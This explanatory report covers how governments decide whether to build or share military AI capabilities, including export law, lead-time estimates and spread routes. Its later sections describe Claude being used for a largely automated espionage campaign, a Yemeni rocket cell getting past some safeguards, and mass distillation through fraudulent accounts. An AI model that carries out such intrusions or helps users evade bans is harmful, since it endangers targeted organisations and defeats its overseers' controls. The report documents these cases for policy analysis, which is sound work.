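# How governments decide which military AI capabilities to develop or share: national security, proliferation and treaty obligations

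## What governments decide, and by what powers

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer drones, sort satellite images, plan strikes, and attack or defend computer networks. A capability here means what a state or group can do with an AI system, including the weapon, model, chips, data or know-how that make it possible. Governments must decide whether to build each capability and who else may have it. Most of the underlying technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Private companies make much of it, so governments are often deciding about a product that already has customers.

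The United States faced such a decision in the spring of 2026. The American AI company Anthropic had built Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software. About 50 organisations had access, and Anthropic wanted to raise that to 120. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that the White House objected because it feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more organisations without degrading service for federal users such as the National Security Agency. Allies wanted the model too. By June the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was in line to become the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

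Three conflicting considerations bear on a request like ENISA's. The first is the advantage of being the only one to hold the capability. An intelligence agency that alone knows of a flaw can exploit it until somebody fixes it, and an ally with the same model may well fix it. The second is proliferation, the spread of a capability to states or groups that did not have it. Every new user adds people who might leak, machines that a spy might enter, and outputs that a rival could collect to train a copy, a technique called distillation. The third is the state's international commitments. These mostly favour sharing in a case like this, since a government that has promised to help defend its allies will struggle to explain why it left their power grids open to attack, but they favour refusal where a treaty forbids transferring a weapon. Refusing can also be risky, because allied networks hold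 some of the refusing government's secrets.

### What can be shared, and how

A government can grant part of an ally's request for a military AI capability, because the capability has separable parts and the supplier keeps a different amount of control over each.

| What passes | What the recipient gains | What the supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A finished weapon, such as an armed drone | Use of the weapon, and a chance to take it apart | Hold back spare parts, munitions and software updates |
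| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | A working copy to run, alter and pass on | Almost nothing |
| Hosted access, the use of a model that stays on its owner's computers | Answers to its own questions | Watch the use, narrow it or end it |
| Chips | Computing power for models of its own choosing | Refuse further deliveries, and inspect if the contract permits |
| Data, such as labelled drone footage | Material to train and test its own systems | Hold back later data |
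| Know-how | The ability to build its own version in time | Nothing, since people remember |
| Findings, such as a list of software flaws | The chance to repair those flaws, or to exploit them | Keep the tool that found them |

For each piece of a military AI capability, a government can decline to build it, build and keep it, share it with conditions, sell it, or publish it. Not every option applies to every piece, since a chip's design can be published but the chip itself can't. Selling and conditional sharing overlap because a seller can attach end-use conditions, which limit what the recipient may do with an item and whether it may pass the item on. Publishing is the only choice that no government can undo, because once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, copies stay in circulation whatever the developer or its government later decides.

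A government can choose not to build a weapon that only a state would pay for, but that option is much weaker for a general-purpose model, which a company builds for commercial reasons and which also has military uses. A government that wants to keep such a model to itself first needs legal power over the company.

The owner of a model that finds software flaws can also combine approaches by keeping the weights, giving close allies hosted access, and sending the findings to whoever maintains the faulty software. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos. By early June about 200 groups had access, and the 150 newest came from 15 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

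### The legal tools

Governments control most of these transfers through export licences, which are permissions to send a controlled item, software or technology abroad or to a foreign person. Officials decide what needs a licence mainly by keeping control lists. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the American lists. The Commerce Control List gives each dual-use entry a classification number, and a separate Munitions List covers weapons. Under "catch-all" rules, an American exporter also needs a licence to supply unlisted items to certain users or for certain uses. The *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2020) contains a similar rule. An exporter of unlisted goods must apply for a licence if it knows, should know or has heard from the authorities that the goods may endanger national security, be used for terrorism or help to make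 weapons of mass destruction.

"Export" has a wider meaning in law than in ordinary speech. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues dual-use licences, defines the term in *§ 734.13 Export* (2016). The definition covers any shipment or transmission out of the country, and also the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A laboratory in Texas that shows controlled designs to a visiting researcher may therefore have exported them to the researcher's home country. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule does not cover releases to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status.

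Which country counts as a person's home country depends on which department's rules apply. Commerce's rules treat a former Iranian citizen who is now a Canadian citizen as Canadian, because they use the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The State Department's rules for weapons data also count Iran, because they consider every citizenship the person has held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

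Export controls can still apply after an item has left the country. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a re-export as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, or its release to a foreign national outside the United States. A firm in Singapore that resells American chips may therefore need permission from the US government. Chinese law requires foreign end users to promise not to change the use of a controlled item, or transfer it to a third party, without consent from the Chinese authorities.

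Commerce can restrict an export much faster with an is-informed letter than by writing a rule or a list. In the letter, it tells one company, usually in confidence, that a stated export now needs a licence. BIS sent such letters to the chip designer Nvidia in 2025 about certain products bound for China, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes. These letters often come before a broader public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The same article describes a June 2026 letter to Anthropic as unprecedented in its breadth. That letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, used two of its models. Commerce cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule on exports of specific items, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export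 Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule on specific items concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, a much narrower group than all foreigners.

It is unsettled whether these tools cover hosted access at all. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that they probably do not. Handing over weights is probably a release, since the weights and the model's architecture together are the working model. But a user who types a question and reads the reply never sees the weights, and BIS has in the past classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules and held that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce's best counterargument is that if a rival can copy the model by collecting enough of its answers, a technique called distillation, then access amounts to a slow release.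 However, the deemed-export rule excludes object code (the version of a program that a computer runs), even though a programmer can, with effort, work back from it to source code. That analogy is strong, but it depends on the existing text of the rules, which Commerce can rewrite.

The United States now requires much the same permission for renting out advanced chips as for shipping them. Since November 2026 an exporter has needed a licence to supply such chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By contrast, China's October 2026 draft list of 23 controlled AI technologies leaves out access to models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks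 tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

### Who decides

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies decide what the United States builds or buys for its own forces, within the budget Congress approves. For transfers abroad, the State Department licenses weapons, the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods, and the Treasury runs sanctions against named countries, companies and people.

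Commerce reviews ordinary licence applications with Defense, Energy and State, which each recommend approval, denial or return without action, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office. If they disagree, the case moves up through a dispute process, and BIS then records the decision. BIS may also check the buyer before it grants the licence and again after the goods arrive. Officials from the reviewing departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS answered that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with standard licensing provisions. The average processing time for a licence rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to BIS figures that the US-China Business Council (2026), a trade association with an interest in faster approvals, took from the bureau's reports to Congress.

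The largest AI decisions of 2026 followed little of this procedure. The 2018 export control statute requires the president to set up an interagency process for new controls on emerging technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Yet the letter to Anthropic went out without interagency review, and the head of BIS told a House committee that the law required none, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When BIS published the November rule on remote use of chips, its press release described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, but did not explain further (BIS, 2026). These are only two cases, but they suggest that decisions about more important capabilities are made closer to the president.

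Chinese law requires higher approval for the most serious export decisions. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) gives the commerce ministry, which licenses dual-use exports, 45 working days to decide on an application. The deadline no longer applies if the export would significantly affect national security. The ministry must then seek approval from the State Council, which is the government's executive, and in some cases also from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A law that the National People's Congress passed in 2020 makes arms exports a state monopoly and requires both bodies to approve every major one. The ministry can also, with approval from above, impose temporary controls on new, unlisted items for up to two years and extend them twice.

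The science ministry writes a separate catalogue of technologies jointly with the commerce ministry. The catalogue lists technologies that nobody may export and those that need a licence; anything else can be exported once the exporter registers the contract, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The October 2026 proposals on AI would revise this catalogue. Published law shows only part of how Beijing decides. Officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to a July Reuters report that AsiaOne cites.

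Most other governments mainly decide whose technology to take and on what terms. Several countries build and sell armed drones, but the most capable models and the best chips come from very few places. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, describes how Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bargain by offering the capital and energy that American companies need for their data centres. They also hedge; Saudi Arabia, facing limits on its purchases of American chips, put $400 million into the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

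Close allies also have to wait for access. ENISA began testing a Mythos model only in September, after months of talks, and Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to examine a later version before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that a US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary preview of certain models for the US government before any other "trusted partner" gets access.

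### Treaties, political commitments and policy

A treaty obligation binds a state in international law because the state has joined the treaty. A political commitment is a public promise between states without that legal force. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a document counts as an international agreement only if the parties intend it to be legally binding. According to a State Department paper, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, the parties' intention is shown by the document's language, not its title. Drafters of a non-binding text tend to write "will" where a treaty would have "shall", and they avoid "agree". These verbs are therefore the first thing to check when judging whether a declaration on military AI binds its signatories.

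Though not legally binding, political commitments may carry "significant moral or political weight", according to the State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* notes that they can also set out the expected terms of a later treaty. The understanding between the United States and China that humans will keep control of decisions on nuclear weapons is a political commitment.

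A state's own policy, such as an export rule, creates no obligations to other states, but it has the most immediate force inside the country. A Chinese company that exports a controlled item without a licence risks a fine of up to ten times the value of the illegal sale. A treaty generally binds a company only after the state has written it into domestic law. China does this partly through export licensing, where officials must consider "international obligations and commitments" in every application they review.

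Treaties, political commitments and policies differ most in how a government can leave them. Arms treaties usually contain a withdrawal clause with a notice period; the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of reasons. Until the period ends, the state remains bound, and other parties can hold it responsible for a breach. A government can abandon a political commitment at any time, but it loses its partners' trust. It can end a policy through its own procedures, sometimes very quickly. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips and model weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models 18 days after imposing them, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier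 AI and Cybersecurity* reports that allied governments had mixed reactions to the episode. The US government had shown that it could cut off their access at once, and no treaty entitled them to notice.

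## Estimating what a capability is worth and how long a lead lasts

When an agency such as ENISA asks for a model like Mythos, the supplier has to know what it would give up by agreeing. That depends on how much better the system is than what the armed forces use today, how long they will take to learn to use it, and how soon a rival will match or counter it. If an army needs four years to learn to use a system and a rival can copy it in one, the army will rarely have an advantage in combat, even if the system did very well in trials.

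### What a new capability demands of its user

The political scientist Michael Horowitz gave the best-known account of how militaries absorb innovations in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his adoption-capacity theory, who benefits from a military innovation depends on two factors, financial intensity and organisational capital. Financial intensity is how much money a state needs to adopt the innovation, which falls if civilian buyers share the cost of development. Organisational capital is a force's capacity to change how it trains, promotes and fights. Horowitz expects to find it in forces that spend heavily on experimentation, define their main task broadly, and have not had decades to settle into one way of working.

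Expensive innovations that require little organisational change tend to favour states that are already rich and powerful, while cheap ones that disrupt established habits favour newcomers. Horowitz's example of the second kind is suicide bombing, which young groups adopted quickly while older ones, such as the Provisional IRA, kept to the methods they knew. Aircraft carriers required both heavy spending and major organisational change. Britain built the first ones, but its navy used the aircraft mostly to scout for battleships. The American and Japanese navies reorganised around carriers and overtook it, and few other navies have followed.

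Horowitz applied the theory to AI in a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He compared AI to the combustion engine, which is not a weapon but improved many weapons. He expected AI to spread fast where civilian companies drive the technology, leaving the first user only a short lead. He expected applications with no civilian market to spread more slowly.

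Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They add that two countries control about 90% of the computing power involved. Almost no other state can afford to build a frontier model, but many states, companies and armed groups can afford to run a model from the previous year.

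The organisational effort needed to use a capability is harder to see and probably matters more. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps then made the software part of its targeting through years of exercises with the engineers present. She reports that a cell of about 20 people could match the work of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A rival that stole the software would lack the experience gained in those exercises.

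The theory is harder to apply to China's armed forces. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) draws on a Georgetown study of thousands of their procurement documents. Bresnick thinks they may want AI decision aids partly to make up for a weak and inexperienced officer corps. Such a corps looks like a poor basis for adoption, since somebody has to notice when the software is wrong. But many of the contracts are small and have short deadlines, which suggests that the buyers are experimenting quickly and cheaply, and Horowitz would count that in their favour.

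### Evidence from Iran and Ukraine

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of enemy positions. Its largest test was the 2026 war on Iran. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to fire.

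The first day was a peak, and after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a consistent White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The tenfold figure is also hard to interpret, because a day of 1,000 strikes needs aircraft, missiles and a long list of targets from before the war, as well as software. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed, so outsiders can't separate its contribution from the rest. A count of targets also doesn't show how much each loss hurt Iran or whether each target was a proper one.

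A strike on a school in the town of Minab killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Al-Monitor reports that a school hit on the first day was in a building that had once been a military complex. Press reports citing US officials attribute the Minab strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The White House maintained that all the campaign's targets were legitimate military ones, and by 26 November the Pentagon had still not released its findings on Minab. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

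These accounts are mostly compatible. If a database still lists a school as a barracks, targeting software can work as designed and still put the school on the target list. The mistake then lies with whoever failed to update the entry, but a faster process also gives people less time to catch it. This matters to a government estimating what such a system is worth, because ten times as many strikes at the same error rate means ten times as many wrong strikes, and more than that if haste raises the error rate. The most important numbers missing from this case are the error rates with and without Maven.

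Ukraine offers a cleaner comparison because drone crews there do the same job with and without AI. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by video link, and jamming often breaks the link just before the drone reaches the target. With AI guidance, the pilot picks the target, the software locks on to it in the camera image, and the drone finishes the flight without the link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimates in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. A crew then needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

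Bondar's figures are still the best published, but they are estimates from the field. No one assigned drones to crews at random, and crews may save the guided ones for targets that suit them. The success rate without AI guidance is also disputed. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, found in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60–80% of Ukrainian attack drones failed to reach their target, so 20–40% succeeded. From that baseline, AI guidance multiplies the success rate by roughly two and a half, compared with about five from Bondar's. Either gain would be large for a cheap add-on. But AI guidance should be compared with the best alternative, and both armies also fly drones on a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect and which needs no AI. Because guidance modules use commercial parts and barely change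 how a drone crew works, adoption-capacity theory predicts that they will spread quickly.

### How long a lead lasts

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lead of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, over open-weight models. Its testers find the closed model that performs as well as a given open-weight model and count the months between the two releases. Defenders can use this interval to estimate how long they have to repair their systems before anyone can download the same hacking ability without the safeguards.

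The most detailed public measurement is of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot described the model as comparable to the best American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested this claim for cyber operations, and CAISI (2026) published the results a week after the release.

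ExploitBench tested whether the models could build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.2, at 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. The most capable closed models did that on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

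In another test, The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it finished once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished six and seven times.

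An attacker may find a one-in-ten success rate good enough. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and failures have no consequences, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. On real networks, defenders notice failed attempts and respond. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also contained a path to the goal that was put there deliberately, and the model started with access to the network.

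The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less from them. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, so it is less certain than the others. Woodward and Rogoyski, who assessed the same results independently, call the remaining gap "real but narrowing". In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could complete a simulated attack from start to finish. By July, four closed models and one open-weight model had completed The Last Ones, a similar simulation.

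AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, CAISI's review of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and two analyses by the research group Epoch AI measure the gap in months.

| Source | What it compares | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | Broad index of capabilities | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | Same index | 4 months on average |
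| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, April 2026 | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against earlier closed models | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |

CAISI's scoring method shows how large a gap in ability a lag of eight months represents. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, fitted so that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Each extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds of solving any given task were more than 12 times as high.

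Developers usually report better results for their own models than outside evaluators do. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare for them. Its eight-month estimate is therefore more trustworthy.

Percentage gaps can mislead even more. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and in October the state-run China Daily put it at about 3%. On an easy test, every model scores near the top and the differences disappear. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a school mathematics contest and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on hard hacking puzzles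 DeepSeek scored about 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

Some analysts think even the estimates in months are out of date. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued after Kimi K3's release that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The same article cites a ranking that put the model behind only the two newest American ones. Fedasiuk may be right about coding and office work, but the joint assessment suggests that China still lags in cyber operations, which should matter more to a defence ministry. The newest estimate, in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), suggests that the gap is widening again, to as much as nine months, and points to chip controls and a crackdown on distillation as reasons.

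Even a nine-month lead is shorter than the years the 18th Airborne Corps needed to absorb Maven. An army that starts reorganising when a new model appears will lose the lead before it finishes, so most of a better model's value goes to forces that can already swap models. Cyber defenders are in a better position because they can act on a list of flaws within days.

Once a rival has caught up, the price of using the capability also drops. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The fall was far steeper in one of its examples, where the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test dropped 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. AISI also saw costs fall in its hacking tests, where a full run on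 the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. So a capability that only a wealthy state can afford to use widely this year may be affordable for a criminal gang in two years.

### "If we do not build it, a rival will"

Short leads make it tempting to argue that restraint is pointless. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a version of this when he writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or places it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". As an argument for a military capability, it needs five premises:

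1. The rival wants the capability and is able to get it.
2. The rival would get it about as soon even if we held back.
3. Holding it alone would give the rival a serious military advantage.
4. Having it ourselves would cancel that advantage, and nothing cheaper would.
5. Building it does less harm, through accidents, spread and alarm abroad, than going without.

China is clearly interested in these capabilities. The procurement documents that Bresnick discusses include requests for drone swarms, algorithms for targeting satellites, and underwater vehicles that might track American submarines. China can develop some capabilities more easily than others, because training large models requires advanced chips, while software that recognises objects in images does not necessarily need them. Bresnick reports that Huawei's newest AI chips will supply less than 1% of the computing capacity that its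 American competitors produce this year.

It is much less clear whether the rival would develop the capability as soon without us. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown share and a share that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. If the American share is large, an American slowdown would slow China too, and an American sprint would help China speed up. They argue that the useful figure is what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which none of the estimates in the table measures.

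People who think the advantage would be serious are often thinking of very powerful AI. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones, and asks what China would be leading in. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained units. Bauschard would accept a specific gap as a reason for alarm, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, similarly treats reaching the frontier, spreading AI through the economy and finding uses for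 it as separate races, and thinks China is better placed in the last two. Bauschard and Bego have the stronger argument about the systems that exist now. Aschenbrenner's claim is about systems that could outweigh all those other factors, and evidence from Maven can't confirm or refute it.

A state needs to match a rival's military capability in some cases but not in others. The obvious way for it to find flaws in its own networks before a rival does is to have a model about as good as the rival's. But defending against a drone swarm mostly takes jammers, interceptors and guns, which a state could build without building a swarm.

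The security dilemma is a problem for the last premise. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm in turn and everyone may end up worse off, even if nobody wanted to attack. He argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when other states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes these preparations hard to tell apart, because the same model can find flaws to repair or to attack, and satellite photographs can't show which use its owner intends. Whether AI makes attacking easier than defending depends partly on policy, since giving defenders early access shifts the balance towards them.

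The dilemma also makes a big lead dangerous for the leader, because a rival government that expects to fall permanently behind may think it safer to act now than to wait. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine. The report warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed that American companies were close to human-level AI.

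Defenders of building military AI reply that the dilemma assumes a rival that arms out of fear and would relax if others did. Bresnick's account of Chinese chip policy supports them. Beijing expects that Washington could cut off its chips at any time, even after a temporary pause in the restrictions, so it will keep subsidising its own industry. If Chinese military AI works the same way, American restraint would create little goodwill. The reply is fair about how hard China will try, but weaker about what it will achieve, for the reason tilmanr and Schaeffer give. It also does not show that the United States has to go as fast as it can.

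Two estimates suggest that the United States is under less pressure to move fast than is often claimed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, which matters more than a research lead of a few months. He estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research speed rises less than proportionally with computing power. Computing power not used for research can run AI workers, including military ones. If China has one unit of computing power and puts half of it into research, the United States, with nine units, could match that half and have 8.5 left against China's 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* converts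 a tenfold advantage in computing power into a lead of one to two years, well above the four to nine months that comparisons of released models suggest.

Amodei proposes slower progress, within limits. In Bauschard's summary, companies in democracies can slow down by as much as the American lead allows, but no more. So even a leading advocate of staying ahead does not argue for maximum speed. His company would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, however, and his view of the danger should be read with that in mind. Parrack adds that any lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing or distilling the models.

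## Estimating how a capability would spread

Capabilities can also spread by routes other than theft and distillation, the two Parrack considers. A recipient may resell what it received, a customer may misuse a hosted model, smugglers may move chips, a developer may publish a model's weights, an expert may change jobs, and an army may pick up an enemy drone that failed to explode. For each route, a government has to estimate what would leak, how quickly, and whether anyone could undo the leak.

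### Weapons and chips

Physical goods spread slowly because whoever passes one on no longer has it. A supplier also has some leverage over a government that might resell weapons, since that government will want spare parts, but very little over an armed group. The CIA gave Afghan fighters about 2,000 shoulder-fired Stinger missiles in the 1980s, offered to buy back the unused ones in the 1990s, and never recovered several hundred.

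Brokers can hide who the real buyer is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes someone who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau and looked for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong to supply European goods that Russia could not buy directly. Catching such a broker stops further deliveries but does not recover goods the buyer already has.

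Model weights spread differently, because a recipient can pass them on and still keep them. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted the files online, and Meta could not recall them. When hundreds of people have the weights, an agreement not to share them fails if any one recipient breaks it.

An enemy that captures a weapon can learn its design, and with an AI weapon it may also obtain the trained model on board. It still lacks the training data and the people who update the software, so its copy becomes outdated. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011 and announced the first flight of a copy almost three years later. An enemy can learn a design faster from software. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group stole the complete development kit for a drone's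 vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, recovering the architecture, the parts list and details of an unannounced product. The two periods are not strictly comparable, because understanding a design is much easier than manufacturing it.

Smuggled chips provide computing power, but the buyer still has to train a model, which takes months, or find one to run. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025, for the Washington research centre CNAS, that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to be a good basis for policy. A House committee endorsed the claim that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had got round American chip controls, CyberScoop reported, but this does not narrow the range. Access to rented chips is easier to cut off because the data centre can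 close the account, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained. According to Anthropic, a small Russia-based team designing an attack-drone swarm rented a graphics processor to train a model.

### Misuse of hosted models

Someone can misuse a hosted model without having a copy of it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, which it later attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports only that "a small number" of these attempts succeeded. The model did 80–90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

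Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The group lost access to Anthropic's model but kept the data it had taken. The model also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to check its work. Independent analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski found the group's software unsophisticated and largely open source, and thought the operation was new in its orchestration and volume. If they are right, other groups could run a similar operation with another model, and banning this group's accounts achieved less than it seems.

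By September 2026 Anthropic had found six cases of people using Claude for weapons programmes or related intelligence and purchasing: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni cell used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon. Before Anthropic banned its accounts, the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude. Anthropic also banned an operator that resold access to life-science researchers, some with military ties, but the operator returned within days.

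The supplier of a hosted model can withdraw access, though the withdrawal doesn't always last, and it can't take back what users have already made with the model. Anthropic's cases cover only the misuse it caught.

### Distillation

A company can distil a rival's model without obtaining the weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was about 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why the accounts were hard to detect individually. Anthropic's September report covered seven companies and much larger numbers.

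| Company | Exchanges in the February statement | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

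The seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

Distillers can adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to another. Safeguards on a single model can also push distillers to other models. Zhipu stopped trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which are not open to the public.

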